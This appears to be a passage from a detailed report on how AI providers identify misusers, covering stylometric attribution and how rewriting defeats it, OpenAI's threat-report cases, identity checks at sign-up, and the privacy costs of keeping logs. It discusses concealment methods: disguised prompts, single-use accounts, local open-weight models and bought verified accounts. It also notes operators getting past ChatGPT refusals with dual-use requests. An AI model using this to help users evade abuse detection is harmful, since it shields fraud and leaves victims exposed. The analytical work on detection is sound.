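American courts also require different amounts of evidence for different decisions. The police need probable cause for a search warrant, a civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Writing style has been most useful for getting search warrants. In 1996 the FBI relied partly on similarities between the Unabomber's manifesto and Ted Kaczynski's letters to get a warrant for his cabin. Agents found a bomb and a copy of the manifesto there, so the case no longer depended on his writing style.

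Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges deciding whether a jury may hear an expert consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it is wrong. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal judge in New Jersey let an FBI specialist point out similarities between threatening messages and the defendant's known writings, but didn't let him tell the jury who had written the messages. A prosecutor who wanted to use a system like PromptPrint would face the same objection, because nobody has measured its error rate on the accounts of suspected criminals.

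Even a correct error rate can mislead a jury. Suppose an expert testifies that only one innocent person in 10,000 would match the defendant's style this closely. If the police found him by searching a million accounts, about 100 innocent people would match just as well, yet jurors may think the chance that he is innocent is only one in 10,000. In the PromptPrint example, 98% of the people who matched at that threshold were innocent. The match would be much stronger evidence if the police had traced the victims' money to his bank account before comparing his writing.

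## How much a careful adversary can hide

So far our phishing operator has used little more than a new email address and a VPN to hide his identity. A careful adversary would also disguise his style, the content of his requests and his habits. Style and metadata are fairly easy to change, but content is harder because the model can't help with a task the user doesn't describe.

### Early experiments with disguised writing

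Researchers began testing defenses against stylometry around 2006. In an early test on the Federalist Papers, Kacmarcik and Gamon changed the conclusion of a standard method by altering 14 words per 1,000, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023). But they altered the word counts directly, without writing a readable essay that had those counts.

Brennan and Greenstadt had people disguise their writing, in some passages by hiding their own style (obfuscation) and in others by copying another author's (imitation). In 2012, they and Afroz extended the experiment to writers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of ordinary prose for comparison, and the researchers kept the 45 writers who best followed the guidelines, according to *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability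 of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021). The researchers called the field *adversarial stylometry*.

*A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that the disguises in one collection of documents had a "devastating effect" on most of the leading methods for identifying authors. In a later study of the same collection, precision was below 5% when the test included imitations. One program, JGAAP, did much better, correctly attributing five of six disguised documents and 22 of 28 undisguised ones. But six documents are too few to show that disguise doesn't work, and *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) cites another study in which the disguises did work against JGAAP. None of these results shows whether someone could keep up a disguise for months.

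### What rewriting did to PromptPrint

PromptPrint matched single prompts against about 828 known WildChat users and ranked the correct user first 64.2% of the time. Patel and colleagues then disguised the prompts in three ways.

Swapping adjectives and adverbs for synonyms barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 64.1% even at the highest rate of substitution. This isn't surprising, since the nouns and verbs stayed the same and short prompts contain few adjectives. Replacing letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets reduced accuracy to between 63.5% and 56.4%, depending on how many letters changed. A provider could convert the letters back, and an English prompt containing Cyrillic letters would look suspicious anyway.

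Paraphrasing the whole prompt had the largest effect, cutting accuracy to 42.9%. That is still two-thirds of the original accuracy and more than 300 times what random guessing would achieve (about 0.1%), which contradicts Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the personal signal "vanishes entirely" under paraphrase. Some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from subject matter, because a paraphrase of a question about a novel still has to mention the novel. Patel and colleagues also used an older paraphrasing model, and a current chatbot might remove more of the signal.

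The paper's conclusion is closer to the truth when a provider is looking for a banned user among strangers. PromptPrint was already poor at this task, with an AUC of 0.603. Paraphrasing made it useless by lowering the AUC to 0.236, which means a stranger's prompt outscored a known user's paraphrased prompt about three times in four.

### Rewriting by newer language models

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, studied people who let an AI assistant polish their messages but aren't trying to hide. They trained attribution systems on each author's original writing and tested them on messages that a small language model had rewritten to sound clear and professional. The table compares their results for LUAR, the authorship network that WildAuth also used, with PromptPrint's.

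| Study and type of text | Candidates | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, prompts | about 828 | 64.2% | 42.9% | 0.1% |
| Malik and Awan, blogs | 50 | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Malik and Awan, work emails | 20 | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| Malik and Awan, news articles | 25 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Rewriting hardly affected the news articles because each journalist covered a fixed subject, which the rewriting preserved. Our operator also has a fixed subject, so if he polishes every prompt but keeps asking about parcels and customs fees, he is more like the journalists than the bloggers.

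How well rewriting hides a writer also depends on the attribution system. A simpler program that counts words and runs of characters still correctly attributed 42.5% of the rewritten blog posts and about 65% of the rewritten emails. Some of the email result came from signatures and quoted text, which a careful adversary would presumably remove. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the program's accuracy on blogs by five percentage points.

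Other researchers found large effects when models hid an author's style on purpose. Wang (2025) reports in *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* that rewriting by small open models brought attribution close to chance, and that these models hid authorship better than much larger commercial ones. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) asked a model whether a certain person had written a text, a question that random guessing would get right half the time. The model was right 89% of the time on ordinary text, but only 51% to 76% of the time when working from rewritten samples.

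An investigator might try to undo the rewriting. *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) describes a model trained to reconstruct Reddit comments from other language models' paraphrases, then tested on paraphrases by GPT-4, which it had not seen in training. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100, the paraphrases scored 21 against the originals and the reconstructions scored 41. But the model made 100 attempts per comment, and the score appears to be for the best one, which an investigator couldn't identify without the original.

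Rewriting protects well-known authors least, a disadvantage that a phisher who has never published anything doesn't share. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make their authors harder to recognize. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to the model that had to name them, the model still attributed an average of 27.5 correctly after rewriting, down from 32.

A model can also help someone pose as another person. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users from only the username and the forum, then showed it the comments without the names. It attributed at least one fake to the imitated user for 74 of the 166 users it knew well and could recognize from their real comments, and for none of the 149 it neither knew nor recognized. The same model wrote and judged the fakes, so we don't know whether they would fool anyone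 else. Still, a provider that matches accounts by style should consider that someone may have copied the style.

### Why many rewritten texts protect less than one

A disguise that works for one message may fail across a whole account. When Malik and Awan pooled each blogger's messages, the system identified all 20 authors from eight original messages each. With rewritten messages, accuracy leveled off near 50%, still ten times the rate expected by chance.

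Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, tested how well people can hide their identity by rewriting everything they post. They took two sets of posts from each of 250 people, rewrote both, and used LUAR to match one set to the other. For single Reddit posts rewritten with their best method, LUAR placed the right person among the top eight candidates only 2.9% of the time, no better than chance. For sets of 16 blog posts, it did so 61% of the time against their best method, and 84% and 94% of the time against two older methods.

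The new method chooses rewrites that make a whole set of texts less like the author's other set and more like other people's writing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead an investigator to the wrong person. They also haven't tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

Hiding was easier when people wrote different kinds of text. In a test with 500 journalists, the system tried to match rewritten tweets to the same people's articles, or rewritten articles to their tweets. It ranked the right journalist first in about 1% to 5% of cases, depending on the method. If our operator moved from courier emails to something quite different and rewrote all his prompts, a provider would probably not recognize his style.

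All of this assumes the provider knows which messages to pool. Someone who opens a new account for every conversation never builds up 16 messages under one account.

### What gave ScopeCreep away

In June 2025 OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer, nicknamed "ScopeCreep", who registered ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. The malware stole passwords and browser cookies from people who had downloaded what looked like a popular gaming tool.

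OpenAI nonetheless found a cluster of these accounts. It credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how that works or what linked the accounts. The link was most likely the code. When the program crashed, the developer pasted the code and the error report into ChatGPT, which showed OpenAI the malware's working servers. Each conversation also picked up where the last one had stopped, so the same server address or unusual function could appear in several accounts. Shared network or device data may have helped too.

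The precautions may still have helped hide the developer's identity and some of the accounts. OpenAI did not name the developer or a group, and said nothing about the person's identity beyond their language. It banned all the accounts it associated with the activity, but it did not say how many there were, and it can't know whether it missed any.

OpenAI described a similar case in October 2025. A Russian-speaking operator ran several ChatGPT accounts through proxies and short-lived servers, but kept working on the same code across conversations. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for components that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging each request separately. The people using the accounts also posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminals, which connected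 them to Russian-speaking criminal groups.

A user can disguise the purpose of a single request quite well, but a long project is harder to disguise. A phisher has an easier task than a malware developer because he can get a fake courier email in one prompt, without pasting anything in, and add his web address after leaving the chat. A copied payment page would be harder to hide if he needed help fixing it.

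Some operators hide their campaign and then describe it to the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation that the company called "Dark Clark". The operators used VPNs and mostly did not write campaign material with ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They used it mainly to write reports to a superior about a supposed research center in Latin America, whose employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. An investigator who saw only the center's public work might have suspected the employees, but the operators had explained the operation in their reports.

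### Habits and connection data

Users can change their habits once they know someone is watching them. In 2022 Meta reported that a Chinese influence operation posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans were asleep. By 2025 the accounts in the "Uncle Spam" case, which OpenAI linked to the same operation, were asking ChatGPT for the best times to post. OpenAI thinks this may have been a reaction to Meta's report. If so, Meta helped the operators remove a useful signal by publishing it.

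Changing every habit at once is harder. STORM-2035, an operation probably linked to Iran, returned to ChatGPT after a ban and kept its lines of work more separate than before. But the operators still prompted in Persian for small batches of English and Spanish tweets. They could have hidden their language by translating the prompts elsewhere first, but translation was part of what they wanted from ChatGPT.

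Splitting work across accounts can itself leave a pattern that links them. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts that each worked on one narrow task, such as adapting a browser extension, and many of them were active in the same short periods. The language, hours and subjects fitted what security companies know about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI didn't have enough evidence of its own to say who ran the accounts.

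IP addresses and email addresses are the easiest signals to replace. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the Russians who promoted a fake think tank in Israel used VPNs. OpenAI still traced the operation to Russia. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led it to a much larger campaign.

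Replacing these details protects a user only if he does it every time. In a Chinese phishing case from October 2025, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A VPN doesn't hide the email address, so investigators who know it can connect the account to what security companies have published about the phishing.

### Stolen access, several providers and private models

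A user can also make the provider's records describe someone else, as the Storm-2139 group did with stolen keys. A false identity document can have a similar effect. With resold access, the payment card and servers in the records belong to the reseller.

A provider can still read the requests and may notice sudden, unusual activity on a key. It can then cancel the key or ban the reseller without learning who wrote the requests. The reseller may know more about its customers because it has to collect their money, so they are trusting a criminal with evidence they hid from the provider.

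An adversary who uses several providers can leave each with only part of the evidence. The Russian operation "Stop News" wrote scripts in ChatGPT and had it turn them into prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the plan for the videos but couldn't confirm which service made them. The other company, if it looked, would have seen requests for short clips with no sign of the wider campaign. Providers can connect such evidence through published reports. OpenAI learned from Anthropic's reporting that an influence operation on Claude was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT the year before.

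A user leaves no record with any provider if he runs an *open-weight model*, one that anyone can download, on his own computer. Some users of the accounts that OpenAI connected to two Chinese hacking groups in June 2025 had asked ChatGPT for help installing models such as DeepSeek locally. OpenAI could see those requests, but not what the users did afterwards with any models they installed.

This is the firmest limit on identification from conversation histories, because better stylometry or account linking can't make up for a missing log. The user needs suitable hardware and may have to use a weaker model, but a courier email doesn't require a very good one. Investigators would have to find our operator through his victims, his web domain or the bank accounts that receive the money. If he rented a server to run the model, the hosting company would have some records, though not necessarily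 his prompts.

### Whether only the careless get caught

Skeptics say that published cases show providers catching careless people. Investigators reply that concealment takes time, people get tired of it, and a single lapse can expose everything they did before. OpenAI adds that misusers who use AI at every step of their work also expose all of it to the provider.

Suppose a user makes a revealing mistake in a share *p* of his sessions, independently each time. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* sessions is

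$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An adversary who makes a mistake in one session out of 100 has about a 10% chance of making at least one in ten sessions and a 63% chance in 100. That supports the investigators' argument about long operations, but the provider also has to notice the mistake. If it notices one mistake in 20, its chance of catching the adversary is only about 5% within 100 sessions and 39% within 1,000. A phisher who needs only ten prompts faces little risk under either calculation.

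The formula also leaves out how much each mistake reveals. ScopeCreep's method of using each account once would have limited what each mistake revealed if the conversations had been about unrelated things. And mistakes aren't really independent. Someone who has automated his precautions may never make one, while someone who doesn't know his prompts reveal his time zone makes the same mistake every day.

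ScopeCreep is some evidence against the skeptics, since the developer took more trouble to hide than most users would. A skeptic could answer that the developer was careless to paste in code that revealed live servers. But if everyone who gets caught counts as careless, no case could count against the skeptics' claim. The investigators' claim is similarly hard to disprove from their reports, because operators who never slipped don't appear in them. Careless users aren't always caught, either. OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which may have been in her real name.

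To settle the dispute, researchers would have to define "careful" by the precautions a person took, before looking at who got caught. They could then examine misusers someone else had found, for example through seized computers, to see which accounts a provider had missed. Suppose the police found 20 operations that had used a provider's models, 14 careless and six careful, and the provider had already banned nine of the careless ones (64%) and one of the careful ones (17%). That would support the skeptics. But the police also miss people, probably the most careful ones.

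A provider could avoid that problem by hiring testers to play the misusers, since it would know every account they used. Some testers would take no precautions, and others would know the detection methods and try to beat them, which the simulated attacker in Magnet's test did not do. The exercise would have to last for months because the investigators' argument is about long operations. If the provider found few of the careful testers after a week but most of them after six months, the investigators would be right about long operations, though a phisher who needed only a week would still escape detection.

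## Whether checking identity at sign-up works better

Our phishing operator can rewrite his prompts, change his card and connect through a VPN. A provider could ask to see his passport before letting him type anything. OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some users for documents, mostly when a user wants a restricted capability or something about an account looks wrong.

### What the two companies ask for

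Didit, a company that sells identity checks, says in its blog post *KYC in the LLM Era* that Anthropic introduced its own checks two months after accusing three Chinese companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users photograph an original passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs.

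A contractor called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't store copies. It says it discloses them to outsiders only in response to valid legal process.

Anthropic also uses ID checks to correct its own inferences. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports, citing a company spokesperson, that the new policy concerned a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. A passport can settle whether a user is a child or a bot, but if Anthropic suspected phishing, it only confirms who the user is.

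OpenAI may ask any user for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. It also requires verification for some products and models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes identity checks, which use a document and sometimes a selfie, and business checks, which use registration numbers and official records. One person can verify only one account or organization, so OpenAI or a contractor presumably compares new applicants with earlier ones. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI won't override the result or give details about it.

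When OpenAI's scheme was new, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it focused on "individual organization verification—not individual user verification". If a firm with 500 employees passes, OpenAI knows the identity of the firm and of whoever handled the paperwork, but it still depends on the firm to identify which employee typed a prompt.

### Stricter checks for cybersecurity work

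Both companies relax some safeguards for security professionals whom they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | People covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Individuals and organizations | The individual, or no default limit for organizations | Two days |
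| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Every applicant must verify their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or redacted test reports. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

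OpenAI now calls its equivalent program Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that its holder is present. The secret on the key can't be copied, so a criminal who buys the account also needs the key or has to log in through the seller's computer. OpenAI withdraws access from people who no longer have a qualifying key. They can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

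Anthropic has a similar rule for API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to connect. Organizations with Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. These rules would have hindered Storm-2139, which used stolen keys. Checking passports at sign-up would not have stopped the group, because the keys belonged to genuine customers.

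### Proposed rules for cloud companies

The main American proposals for customer identification cover companies that rent out computing power, not companies that run chatbots. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn who was developing the most powerful models. Developing those models requires far more computing power than a phisher would rent.

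In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security went further and proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers. If our operator lived abroad and ran an open-weight model on a rented American server, the hosting company would have to find out who he was. The rule would not apply if he ran the model on his own computer.

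The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, but is based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a more recent post on an identity-checking company's blog, still refers to the final rule as forthcoming. It adds that by January 2026 the bureau had made customer checks a condition of export licenses for advanced AI chips.

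Business groups opposed the cloud rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such requirements "costly, burdensome" and asked the government to revise or rescind the executive order behind them. It wanted companies to adopt better security practices instead. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

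### What a verified name adds

Checking identity documents makes it much easier to recognize someone who returns after a ban. Suppose a provider checks the passports of a million people opening accounts, 100 of whom it has banned before. If 30 of the 100 (an invented figure) show the same passport as last time, comparing passport numbers would find all 30 and almost no one else. PromptPrint's strictest threshold would find about two of the 100, along with 100 innocent people. Matching becomes less reliable if people can show a different document the second time, because the provider then has to compare names and birth dates, which strangers sometimes share.

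Checking identity at sign-up works only if the provider checks everybody. Under the current schemes, a person who loses a verified account can open an ordinary one without showing identification. The provider also has to compare new users' names with those of people it has banned, which OpenAI may have failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Checking identity at sign-up also makes it easier to find the person behind an account. Microsoft needed a lawsuit and carelessness by some of the defendants to name four members of Storm-2139. With a verified account, the police can ask for the name on the identity document and, if it's genuine, use it to find the user.

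Documents can also establish facts that conversations can't, such as citizenship, which a passport shows but prompts written in Russian don't. Citizenship mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered a block on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the order came after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), too soon to show whether ID checks could have enforced it.

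The name on a verified account may not be the user's, particularly when someone misuses the account. For example, phishers might use ten of 10,000 verified accounts. If eight of the ten phishers bought their accounts so that the police couldn't trace them by name, the name on file would be correct for 99.9% of all accounts but for only two of the phishers' ten. The other eight names would belong to people who sold their accounts or had their documents stolen. A seller didn't write the prompts, but he may know who paid him, so his name is still a useful lead.

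### Stand-ins and bought accounts

A criminal can show a forged or stolen document, pay someone to verify on his behalf, or buy an account that has already been verified. Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it doesn't stop a stand-in who uses his own passport and face. The people behind the North Korean job scheme recruited helpers in the United States to receive laptops, and could presumably ask them to complete identity checks with a driver's license too.

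OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of these checks don't state how often such tricks succeed. The best measurements come from other industries and are only analogies. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from sellers. The sellers avoided paying for phone numbers by using free internet calling services, and the researchers suspected that some also paid people to complete the checks. The price of such accounts fell by 30–40% until Google penalized the phone carriers that sellers abused most. Google could therefore influence the price, but sellers stayed in business. A passport and a live face are harder to supply than a phone number, so verified AI accounts should cost more.

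Even a high price for bought accounts would mainly hurt people who need many of them. If each account cost $50, the three companies that used 24,000 accounts to copy Claude would have had to spend $1.2 million, plus more to replace any that Anthropic banned. Our operator needs only one account, and a single successful theft could pay for it.

Checks are also weaker when a provider leaves them to an intermediary. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), in *Global Shell Games*, posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. International standards require such firms to identify their clients, but in 48% of the replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Like these firms, an app company that resells access to Claude or GPT has an incentive not to turn customers away. Anthropic limits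 this risk in its cyber program by requiring customers to get separate approval before they use the program to serve clients. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let those clients prompt the model themselves.

### Honest people who can't pass

A provider that relies on inference can mistake an innocent person for a criminal, while an identity check more often errs by rejecting someone who isn't suspected of anything. If 1% of honest people failed, a check on a million new users would reject about 10,000 of them. That is 100 times as many as PromptPrint would wrongly match at its strictest threshold, but being asked for another photo is much less serious than being mistaken for a phisher.

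Nobody outside the companies knows the failure rate, but failures happen. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user had tried a passport, a driver's license and a national ID without success. Another was locked out after two attempts with an ID they said was valid. OpenAI also corrected a technical fault in Daybreak's verification process, removed the access of the people affected and told them to reapply, with no guarantee that it would approve them again.

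Some people have no document to show. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official ID, many of them children. Others have only a digital ID, which both companies refuse, or live in a region where a program such as Daybreak isn't available.

A genuine document can also count against its owner. Tech Times UK reports that people in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents, as well as the subscriber in New Zealand, complained of losing access to Claude after verifying. Anthropic's published rules don't name Russian citizenship as a reason for suspension, but an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification. A passport shows its holder's citizenship but not where they live, so a provider that confused the two would wrongly exclude emigrants.

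### Keeping copies of passports

Conversation logs can embarrass people if they leak, and some contain identity documents that users pasted in. Every record in a verification database links a name to a document and often a face. A thief could use the documents to open accounts elsewhere, including verified AI accounts. People can replace a passport but not their face, which is partly why Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, worried about the facial data in Anthropic's policy.

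Using a contractor keeps the images off the AI company's systems, but the contractor then becomes a target. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that intruders who had attacked one of its customer-service contractors might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals over users' ages. Anthropic's appeals involve the same kind of data. A provider could reduce the danger by having its contractor delete the images soon after a check and keep only a scrambled code for each document, which would be enough to recognize the same document later.

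### Checking only the riskiest uses

A provider can avoid many of these problems by asking for documents only from people who want dangerous capabilities. If one user in 100 needs them, a check with a 1% failure rate would reject about 100 honest people per million users instead of 10,000, and everyone else could keep using the ordinary service. The contractor would also hold far fewer passports. Many security firms already have registrations and accreditations, so the provider can check their line of work as well as their names.

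A verified account with relaxed safeguards is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so a program that grants such accounts needs hardware keys and short-lived credentials more than an ordinary chatbot does. It also needs continued monitoring. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that its extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

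Restricting checks in this way would have little effect on our operator. He wants a polite email about a parcel, which any ordinary chatbot can write, so the provider would never ask for his passport. To catch him by checking documents, a provider would have to demand them from everyone who wants help with an email, and he could still pay someone else to show theirs. For ordinary accounts like his, the provider still has to rely mainly on what the user types and how they connect.

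## What identification costs ordinary users

A provider that searches its logs for our phishing operator also has to search everyone else's conversations. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, even a perfect detector would process 9,999 innocent people's conversations for each person it caught. Most of those people would never notice, but the provider has to store many of their conversations to search them, and other people may then read them.

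### Why the search has to cover everyone

A provider has to check every user, because it can't tell beforehand who is innocent. How much of their conversations it has to keep depends on what it is looking for. Software can detect a request for a fake bank login page as it arrives and then discard the text. To catch a scheme split across sessions, the provider has to keep something from every session, because it can't know at the time which ones will matter later. Recognizing a banned user by writing style is more intrusive still, because the provider has to measure how every new customer writes.

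Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* uses the argument about split schemes to justify storing data. Since June 2026, the company has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic expected this to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

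### How long providers keep conversations, and who may read them

The table covers the consumer versions of three chatbots. The retention periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period |
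| Longer periods | As long as security or the law requires | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their safety scores up to 7 | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |
| Review by people | Reviewers check possible violations | Reviewers check some flagged chats | Reviewers, including contractors, read some chats for quality and safety |
| What police need | A warrant for conversations, at least a subpoena for account details | A legal demand, such as a warrant for conversations | An enforceable legal request |

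OpenAI and Anthropic may also give data to the police without a warrant or subpoena in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. Both normally tell users about a government request unless the law forbids it.

Private modes shorten these periods but don't prevent storage. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days. Google keeps one for 72 hours, and human reviewers may see it for safety reasons. Google keeps chats its reviewers have seen even after the user deletes them, and OpenAI doesn't promise to delete chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

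Anthropic's longer retention periods apply to chats that its automated systems have flagged, and a flag doesn't prove misuse. If Anthropic used a detector with Magnet's error rate from the earlier example, it could keep the flagged chats of about 35,700 innocent people per million users for two years. A novelist whose fictional ransom note was flagged in 2026 could still have a safety score on file seven years later.

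### What people put in their conversations

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. Search engines had indexed the links, often to the users' surprise. The researchers removed the chatbots' answers, replaced obvious identifiers such as email addresses with scrambled codes, and used a language model to search the remaining text for private information.

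The model found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. Locations were the most common kind, followed by personal details such as names and jobs. The model also found health conditions, bank details and passwords. The 8% is rough because the method agreed with expert reviewers on only 77.5% of a test sample. The figure includes some mentions of other people but excludes religion, politics and sexual orientation, which the researchers considered too subjective to label. Conversations that people never shared may well contain more private information.

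Users revealed more private information in longer conversations. Of the 2,036 conversations in which the user typed over 15,000 characters, 20% contained private information. There were 1,182 separate disclosures in these conversations, and 709 (60%) came in the final quarter of the conversation. Each of the first three quarters had between 12% and 15%.

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people gradually lose their caution. People may also need to give their details at the end, for example when a complaint letter is ready and lacks only a name and address. Part of the pattern could also come from the researchers' method, because they selected long conversations by characters but divided them into quarters by messages. If they numbered the messages from one, a conversation consisting of a single long pasted document would fall entirely into the final quarter.

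People who use a chatbot for real problems give it the information an investigator would need to identify them. Someone disputing an electricity bill, for example, has a reason to include their address, which a malicious user has a reason to leave out. Identification methods therefore work best on ordinary users, whom the provider isn't looking for.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers to use. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days, the New York Times reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller identified customer 4417749 from her searches, which included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the surname Arnold. She was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers.

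She had also searched for hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine, which made her look seriously ill. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for worried friends. The reporters had identified the right person, but anyone who judged her health from the log would have been wrong.

AOL withdrew the file and apologized, but other people had already copied it. AOL's main mistake was to give all of a person's searches the same number. Searches for landscapers in a small town and for a common surname don't identify anyone separately, but together they led to one house. A chatbot user can reveal that much in a single message.

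### How stored logs come to serve other purposes

*Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* (Gross, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order arose from a copyright dispute unrelated to misuse, in which The New York Times and other publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

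In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers must keep the conversations confidential, whereas AOL made its data public. But the users whose conversations were included weren't parties to the lawsuit and had no practical way to object.

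Other litigants can also ask for data. In April 2026, OpenAI published a procedure for lawyers who want a user's data in a civil case, which includes notifying the user where possible.

Police can also start from a prompt and ask who typed it. In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known US warrant seeking this information from OpenAI. An undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child abuse site, who mentioned ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. The warrant sought details of the account behind those prompts. According to Forbes, the agents didn't need OpenAI's answer to identify the man, because he had told them enough about his life.

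A warrant for a named account affects one customer, but finding the author of a prompt may require a search through everyone's conversations. Under OpenAI's current rules, a government request must identify the account unambiguously. A request that quotes an unusual prompt word for word might meet that requirement, but a request for everyone who had asked for a courier email should not.

Such requests are still few but increasing quickly.

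| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

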